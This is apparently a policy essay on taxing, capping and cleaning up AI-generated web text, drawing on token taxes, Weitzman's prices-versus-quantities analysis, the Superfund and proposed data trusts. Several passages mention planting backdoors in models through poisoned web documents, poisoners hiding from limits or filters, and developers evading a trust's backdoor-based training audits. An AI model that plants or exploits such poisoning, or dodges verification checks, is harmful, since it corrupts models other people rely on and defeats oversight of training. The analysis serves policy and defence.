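A government that can't count synthetic pages could tax something easier to measure. The most discussed option is to tax the tokens that AI companies sell. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers a token tax as a way to replace wage tax revenue if AI displaces many workers, but explicitly excludes taxes meant to correct externalities from its analysis.

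Their tax would be poorly suited to controlling pollution. To avoid discouraging production, it would apply only to final consumers and exempt business use. It would tax a person asking a chatbot for a recipe but not a content farm generating 10,000 articles.

Even without that exemption, most of the tax would fall on text that never reaches the web. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day and assumes 750 tokens for an average prompt and its answer, for a total of about 1.9 trillion tokens a day. If 23.6 percent of the pages in the June 2026 crawl are synthetic and average 1,000 tokens each, they hold about half a trillion tokens, equal to about six hours of that traffic. The web is much larger than one crawl, but even a hundred times as many synthetic pages would equal less than a month of OpenAI's traffic.

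A rate high enough to discourage harmful pages would therefore penalize everyone else. A charge of $3 on a 1,000-token article equals $3,000 per million tokens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a rate of 10 percent as its example. At a price of $10 per million tokens, that would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of the article, too little for any publisher to notice.

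Token counts for the same sentence also differ between languages, and companies could under-report their sales. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose that the cloud companies running the models check the figures. They describe self-hosted models as a core problem, because no cloud company or AI provider stands between the user and the model.

In *Misinformation as Information Pollution*, Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023) propose taxing social media companies on the misinformation that spreads on their platforms. They doubt that anyone could calculate the harm accurately, so they would set a target for reducing misinformation and choose tax rates to meet it, as some economists recommend for carbon. The tax would apply only to claims that reached a certain level of engagement. Each platform could decide how to respond, for example by changing what it recommends or charging users who cause trouble.

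This tax follows harm to readers more closely than a token tax does, provided that someone can decide fairly what counts as misinformation, a question Kazemi and Mihalcea leave open. It follows harm to training much less well, because a crawler saves a false page whether or not anyone reads it, so documents can plant a backdoor in a model without going viral.

Kazemi and Mihalcea also describe the economist Paul Romer's proposal for a tax on revenue from targeted advertising, meant to push large platforms towards a different business model. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, and many content farms depend on it, but so do newspapers. A general tax on advertising would take money from the people who write original articles, and if they wrote less, the synthetic share of the web could rise. The tax would also miss the many AI-written pages that belong to businesses such as plumbers and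 clinics, which advertise only themselves. Nor would it deter someone planting a backdoor, who doesn't need advertising.

A narrower tax on advertising payments to confirmed networks of machine-written sites would target the harm more directly. The advertising company could deduct the tax before paying the site owner, so the government could collect it without having to find the owner. In the United States, a charge aimed only at publishers might be unconstitutional. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

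### When a charge beats a cap

If a regulator knew everyone's costs, a charge and a cap could produce the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when the regulator is unsure of the costs. A charge fixes what polluters pay per unit but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

If avoiding pages costs the three publishers twice as much as the regulator expected, the $30 charge leads them to avoid about 27 units instead of 55. That is the right response, because each unit still does only $30 of harm. A cap of 65 units would force them to avoid all 55, even though the last ones would cost $60 each to avoid.

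The answer changes if serious damage begins at 70 units. The charge would then leave the total at more than 90, while the cap would hold it at 65. Weitzman's rule expresses this as the advantage of a charge over a cap:

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is how steeply the cost of avoiding another unit rises, b is how steeply the harm from another unit rises, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. A charge is better when c is larger than b.

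For ordinary synthetic text, the harm from each additional page seems to rise gently as pages accumulate, which favours a charge. But c, the slope of the marginal cost of cutting pages, may be small too. If millions of pages earn only a few cents each, a slightly higher charge could remove most of them and a slightly lower one hardly any. Nobody has measured either slope for the web.

A firm limit suits backdoors better than a charge, because the harm jumps once there are enough poisoned documents. But the people who plant those documents would hide what they do to avoid the limit.

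### Pages from untaxed countries

A charge in one country can move pollution elsewhere instead of reducing it. Bornstein and Bedi describe how companies facing carbon rules move to places with looser ones, and how many emissions-trading systems give out free allowances to keep them from leaving. Websites can move much more easily than steelworks, and a page does the same harm to a crawl wherever its publisher lives.

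Suppose the countries with a charge produce 40 percent of the world's synthetic pages, and the charge halves their output. The world total would fall by 20 percent. If publishers elsewhere replaced 60 percent of the missing pages, the total would fall by only 8 percent, and publishers subject to the charge would have lost business to those foreign competitors.

Choosing where to collect a tax can limit some of this avoidance. Irwin, Wu and Barez would tax tokens where the customer is billed, so an AI company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centres. A publisher could still avoid it by buying the text through a foreign account or running a downloaded model. A tax on advertising shown to a country's own readers would cover foreign sites that want those readers, but not sites whose readers live elsewhere.

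Taxes on foreign companies also invite retaliation. When several European countries taxed the revenues of large digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a coalition of countries would be harder to pressure than one acting alone. A large coalition would also leave publishers fewer untaxed countries to move to, although a few would be enough for a publisher who needs only a server and a domain name.

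## Pooled funds for cleanup and for clean archives

A charge gives publishers a reason to post fewer synthetic pages, but it doesn't clean up the pages already online, and nobody can bill a publisher who has disappeared. The United States had a similar problem with abandoned chemical dumps, and in 1980 Congress created a fund, known as the Superfund, to clean them up.

### How the Superfund works

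The law followed the discovery of badly contaminated places such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with an old chemical dump. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains who has to pay. The list includes a site's past and present owners and operators, the companies whose waste ended up there, and the hauliers who chose the site. Courts have read their liability as:

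- strict, so a company pays even if it was careful
- joint and several, so one company may have to pay the whole bill
- retroactive, so it covers waste dumped before the law existed.

Suppose ten companies used the same landfill and nine have since gone bankrupt. The government can usually make the tenth pay for the entire cleanup, unless that company proves that its share of the harm is separate from the rest.

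The EPA can make the responsible companies do the cleanup, or do it first and recover the cost from them. If it can't find anyone able to pay, a trust fund covers this cost, which is known as the orphan share.

Industry taxes originally supplied most of the fund's money. By 1995, refineries and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel on oil, and manufacturers paid up to $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Larger corporations also paid a small tax on their income. An oil company owed the tax whether or not it had spilled anything, because Congress reasoned that oil-based and other commercial chemicals were common sources of contamination.

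### Lapsed taxes, slow cleanups and lawyers' bills

Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995, and the tax money ran out in fiscal year 2003. General taxpayers then supplied most of the fund. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double the old rates, and the oil tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel.

Much of the tax revenue replaced money that Congress had been providing. Before the taxes returned, Congress provided roughly $1.2 billion a year. For fiscal year 2026 it provided $282.8 million, while the EPA planned to spend $1.60 billion in tax receipts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). The taxes therefore added only about $0.7 billion a year. Tax receipts are also hard to predict, since those for 2024 were roughly half the original estimate.

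Cleanup has been slow. In the 1990s, GAO found that the EPA took an average of 9.4 years after a site's discovery just to evaluate and process it for the national list of the worst sites. The EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025* shows 459 sites taken off that list since the programme began and 1,343 still on it. Only one whole site came off in 2025. These figures understate the progress, because the EPA has brought human exposure under control at 1,505 sites. *Superfund*, a GAO director's testimony to the Senate (Gómez, 2025), reports that EPA officials blame the slow pace partly on falling budgets and partly on the difficulty of the remaining sites.

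In Superfund's early years, much of the money was spent on disputes over who should pay. Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, reported that companies and insurers had spent about $11.3 billion by 1991, 36 percent of it on these disputes and other transaction costs instead of cleanup. For insurers alone, the share was 88 percent in the late 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office put the share at 27 percent of federal and private spending combined. Litigation had decreased by the time of GAO's *Superfund* (2009).

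Under the liability rules, the EPA has still obtained about $52.5 billion in commitments to carry out or pay for cleanups since 1980. It has been less successful at recovering its own spending. Bureaucracy Times' *EPA Recovered Just 40% of Superfund Cleanup Costs as Oversight Gaps Persisted* (2026) describes a GAO audit of $19.2 billion in spending between 1996 and 2024, of which the EPA had recovered $7.7 billion. The EPA had identified at least one possible payer at 1,491 of the 1,622 sites, but some of these payers had no money, no longer existed or had a good legal defence. At a former wood-preserving plant in Georgia, the EPA spent more than $60 million and recovered $556,004.

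### Which parts suit the web

The trust fund suits pollution with no identifiable polluter better than the liability rules do. Cleanup can start before anyone knows who is responsible, and nobody has to trace a particular release because the tax falls on an industry whose products often cause the damage. On the web, AI companies would pay the tax. The orphan share would include text from anonymous publishers and from open-weight models that people run privately.

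Joint and several liability would work badly. A small AI company whose chatbot wrote one in every thousand synthetic pages could have to pay to clean up all of them. It would sue its larger competitors for their shares, and the courts would have to decide whose model wrote what. Retroactive liability would punish publishers for pages that were lawful and sometimes useful. Even for toxic waste, Congress later exempted many recyclers and people who had contributed only tiny amounts.

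The Superfund also deals with particular places, whereas synthetic text is spread across tens of millions of domains. The closest equivalent to a Superfund site is a source that many developers rely on, such as Wikipedia, where one repair can benefit all of them.

### What cleaning up data could mean

A cleanup crew can dig up contaminated soil and take it away, but a fund has no right to delete other people's web pages. Deleting them also would not remove the copies in old crawls or undo their effect on models already trained.

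A fund could instead publish a cleaned copy of a crawl, or a list that developers apply to the copies they already have. The list could give each page's address, a digital fingerprint of its text, and scores for qualities such as repetition and the likelihood that a model wrote it. Scoring pages would be more useful than deleting them, because one developer may want rephrased text that another would discard.

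Any number of developers can use the same list at almost no extra cost. But the list needs continual updating, because each crawl finds new pages.

Another drawback of a public list is that poisoners can see which of their planted pages the fund has caught. The fund could show that part of the list only to developers it has vetted, although small groups might find it harder to qualify.

### What a fund could buy

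Pooled funds could pay for detection tools. Huang and Siddarth expect the richest companies to develop the best tools for finding AI-generated text and good data, and doubt that everyone else will get fair access. They propose that a consortium develop shared tools, paid for by membership fees or, if those fall short, by public money. Some of the people in charge would have to come from outside the industry, to stop established companies from writing the standards to suit themselves.

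Testing each of the 33.6 million domains in the June 2026 crawl once would cost about $34 million at the commercial price mentioned earlier, which is about $1 a site. If 30 developers each paid for the same test, they would spend about $1 billion in total. Many small sites have too little text to test, so the cost could be lower. A fund could also pay people to check sites in languages that detectors handle badly.

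Shared datasets have so far run on very little money. *The Atlantic* reported in 2025 that one family's foundation had provided almost all of Common Crawl's funding for 15 years. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023.

Pooled funds could also pay for dated archives. The Internet Archive has saved web pages since 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025. It records when it captured each page, which is better evidence of age than a date on the page, because a publisher can change that date. Text archived before late 2022 is very unlikely to come from a chatbot.

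Demand for training data is making archives harder to maintain. In August 2025, Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from most of its pages, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. A fund could pay for storage and for duplicate copies in several countries. It could also offer websites a delayed deposit, in which an archive would save their pages now but keep them closed for some years.

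New human writing is expensive. At an assumed 50 cents a word, $10 million would buy 20 million words, a trivial addition to the English web but about 7 percent of the Montenegrin text in the 2024 collection described earlier. The money would therefore do the most good in small languages and on neglected subjects. Paying by the word would tempt people to submit chatbot text. Grants for interviews, recordings or local reporting would be harder to cheat, because the fund could ask for evidence of the work.

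Making old material available costs less per word. In 2025, with support from Microsoft and OpenAI, Harvard released a dataset of nearly a million public-domain books, containing about 242 billion tokens. Most such books are at least a century old, so they add variety but no recent knowledge.

The last use is repairing sources that many developers trust. Huang and Siddarth point out that, even before chatbots were common, much of the Scots-language Wikipedia was wrong and bots had written most of the articles in Cebuano and Swedish. Researchers had trained models on such text because they assumed that Wikipedia was reliable. A fund could pay fluent speakers to check the most-used articles, although it would have to avoid driving away the volunteers who already do this.

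AI companies, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, already pay the Wikimedia Foundation for fast, well-organised access to its content through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The service brought in about $3.4 million in the 2023–24 financial year, less than 2 percent of the foundation's income. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit can threaten to withhold its posts, but anyone can copy Wikipedia's articles for free under its licence. How much a source can charge therefore depends more on its ability to refuse access than on how useful it is or how much repair it needs.

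### A trustee for uncontaminated data

Burden and colleagues propose a "data trustee", a trusted body such as an international organisation, to store whatever pre-2022 data still exists and collect as much data as possible now. They think data from 2024 may still be clean enough, because later tools may be able to remove the fairly crude AI text of that period. After that, the trustee would add only material it could verify as uncontaminated.

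Companies with large clean datasets would have to give access to anyone who could show a need for it, especially newcomers. They would be paid based on reasonable costs, not whatever a monopolist could charge. For sensitive data, the trustee could use federated learning, in which a developer sends its model to the data and gets back only the changes from training. Popular chatbot platforms would also have to let competitors offer their models to users, so that newcomers could collect user ratings.

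Burden and colleagues want new rules because European competition law is a slow way to obtain data. A newcomer would have to prove that the company holding the data dominates a market and has abused that position by refusing access without good reason. This would take years of litigation, which start-ups that depend on investors seldom plan their business around.

A global fund would collect a royalty each time a developer trained on the trustee's data. The royalty could depend on how much the training mattered to a commercial product, and non-commercial research might pay nothing. The fund would give some of the money to the main contributors and use the rest to run the archive.

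The proposal borrows from two agreements on genetic resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a company that wants to study a country's plants or microbes generally needs that country's consent and negotiates how to share the benefits with it. The plant-genetics treaty of 2001 avoids separate negotiations for 64 food and fodder crops. Countries put seeds into a common pool, and breeders take them under a standard contract. A breeder who sells a new variety but stops others from using it for research and breeding must pay 0.77 percent of the variety's sales into a shared fund.

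The treaty's record shows that royalties can take years to bring in money. The treaty came into force in 2004, but its fund received its first payment of this kind only in 2018, when a vegetable-seed company paid $119,083. New varieties take years to develop, and breeders owe nothing if they leave them open for further research. The royalty that Burden and colleagues propose would be due when a model is trained, so the money should arrive sooner. However, developers can copy old Common Crawl snapshots for free, so they would pay mainly for private archives, which raise the most serious privacy problems.

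### A public trust with a share of revenue

Chan and colleagues propose a national trust in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. A board of trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf and report to the legislature. The trust would crawl the web itself, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and check the results for errors and poisoning. It would also seek data that crawlers can't reach, either by asking users of large platforms to transfer it or through a law requiring the transfer.

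Commercial developers would pay a percentage of their revenue to license the data. The money would go to national funds that support creators and people who lose their jobs to AI. Chan and colleagues compare this to Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs, which pays musicians. The licence could also require developers to audit their models' output and filter out poor content, so the trust could help prevent pollution as well as pay for the damage.

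For this to work, developers must not train on other web data as well. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on crawling infeasible, so they suggest three checks:

1. The trust hides secret pairs of inputs and outputs in its data. A model that has trained on the data should give the secret output when it receives the matching input.
2. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. The trust repeats some of these stretches and checks that it gets nearly the same result.
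3. The company that hosts the finished model confirms that it is the one the trust checked.

The hidden pairs are harmless backdoors. They would not reveal that a developer had trained on its own data as well as the trust's. A good poison filter might also remove the pairs, so an honest developer could fail the test. Repeating parts of the training would provide better evidence, but it is expensive, and Chan and colleagues know of no method that is formally guaranteed to catch cheats. The third check fails if a developer runs the model on its own hardware and keeps the final weights secret.

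Developers might join voluntarily if the trust saved them work and could license pages whose copyright status is uncertain. Chan and colleagues also suggest a certificate like the Fair Trade label, or a law requiring the trust's permission for commercial training on web data. They warn that the trust would lose bargaining power as synthetic data improved. Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that it would keep some of that power, since the best mixtures were still more than half web text.

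| | Burden and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | A trusted body, possibly international | A national public trust |
| Main data | Pre-2022 data and verified later data | Current web data, user data and human ratings |
| Who pays | Developers, each time they train on it | Commercial developers, from revenue |
| Who receives the money | Main contributors and the archive | Creators, displaced workers and possibly the trust |

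Aplin and colleagues recommend starting smaller, with pilot data trusts or cooperatives in particular sectors. For example, a trust for one country's local newspapers could test the licences and payments without covering the whole web.

### Who pays and who decides

Under both proposals, developers pay for using data, not for polluting the web. A newcomer that had never released a model would owe the royalty that Burden and colleagues propose. An established company with its own clean archive might owe nothing, even if its chatbot had added a lot of text to the web. Charging a share of revenue comes a little closer to making polluters pay, because companies that sell more AI text generally earn more. But a company could avoid that payment too by training only on private and synthetic data.

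Critics of the Superfund taxes made a similar complaint, because companies owed the taxes even if they had released nothing or had already paid for their own cleanup.

Whoever controls a central dataset can influence what many models learn. Chan and colleagues worry that AI companies might lobby or corrupt the trustees, and that a government might force the trustees to remove embarrassing facts. They suggest strict conflict-of-interest rules, independence like that of a central bank, and a share of the revenue for the trust so that it doesn't depend on government funding. Publishing a reason for each large deletion would also help outsiders notice politically motivated ones.

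An international body would be less exposed to any one government, but it would need countries to agree on its rules. Burden and colleagues themselves doubt that a coordinated international response will come soon.

### Copyright, privacy and age

Most web pages carry no licence, so their authors keep all the rights. An archive may be allowed to preserve a page but not to license it for AI training. Lawmakers would have to give a trust the power to grant such licences, and writers who had never agreed would probably demand payment or a way to opt out.

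The cleanest data is often the most private. People who wrote emails and messages before 2022 did not expect anyone to train AI on them, and one person's consent would not cover the others in the conversation. Federated learning lets a model train on messages without their owners handing them over, but the model can still memorise and repeat parts of them.

European privacy law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Chan and colleagues think a trust could make this easier by letting people apply to one organisation instead of hundreds of developers. But each deletion changes an archive that is meant to stay fixed.

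A central archive is also a tempting target for hackers. In 2024, attackers stole the details of about 31 million user accounts from the Internet Archive. Burden and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately contaminate a central archive, which would defeat its purpose. Independent copies with published fingerprints would make tampering easier to detect, but each extra copy of private data increases the risk of a leak.

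An archive that ends in 2022 also contains a shrinking share of the information a new model needs. The trustee would have to keep adding verified human text, which brings back the problem of telling who or what wrote it.

### A levy that still rewards prevention

If a fund cleans the web whatever AI companies do, they have less reason to limit the pollution. The effect depends on how the fund raises its money, as an invented example shows. Assume that:

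- AI companies covered by the levy have combined revenue of $100 billion a year
- the levy is 0.1 percent of revenue
- every company pays, and none moves its sales abroad to avoid it.

The levy raises $100 million. The fund spends $34 million on testing domains, $20 million on archives, $25 million on new human material, $15 million on repairing shared sources and $6 million on administration. If receipts came to half the estimate, as the Superfund's did in 2024, they would not cover even the testing and the archives.

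A company with $20 billion in revenue owes a levy of $20 million. It would owe the same amount if it spent $5 million on a watermark that survived ordinary editing, so the levy gives it no reason to improve its watermark.

Now suppose the fund halves the levy for companies whose text it can reliably recognise on the web. The better watermark would save the company $10 million a year for an outlay of $5 million. The fund would collect less, however. Write R for total revenue, r for the levy rate, s for the share of revenue that belongs to companies with the discount, and d for the discount. Receipts are then

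r × R × (1 − s × d)

If companies with half the revenue qualify, s and d are both 0.5, and receipts fall to $75 million. To collect $100 million again, the fund would have to raise the rate to about 0.133 percent.

The discount rewards companies for making their text easy to identify, not for producing less of it or making it more accurate. The fund would have to test the marks itself. The companies that pay the levy would also cover the cost of finding text from open-weight models.

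Free cleaning could also make developers careless about their own data. A developer who relied only on a shared filter would have no protection against the poisoned documents that the filter missed. The fund could reduce that risk by publishing its known error rates with each dataset and paying independent teams to look for what it had missed.
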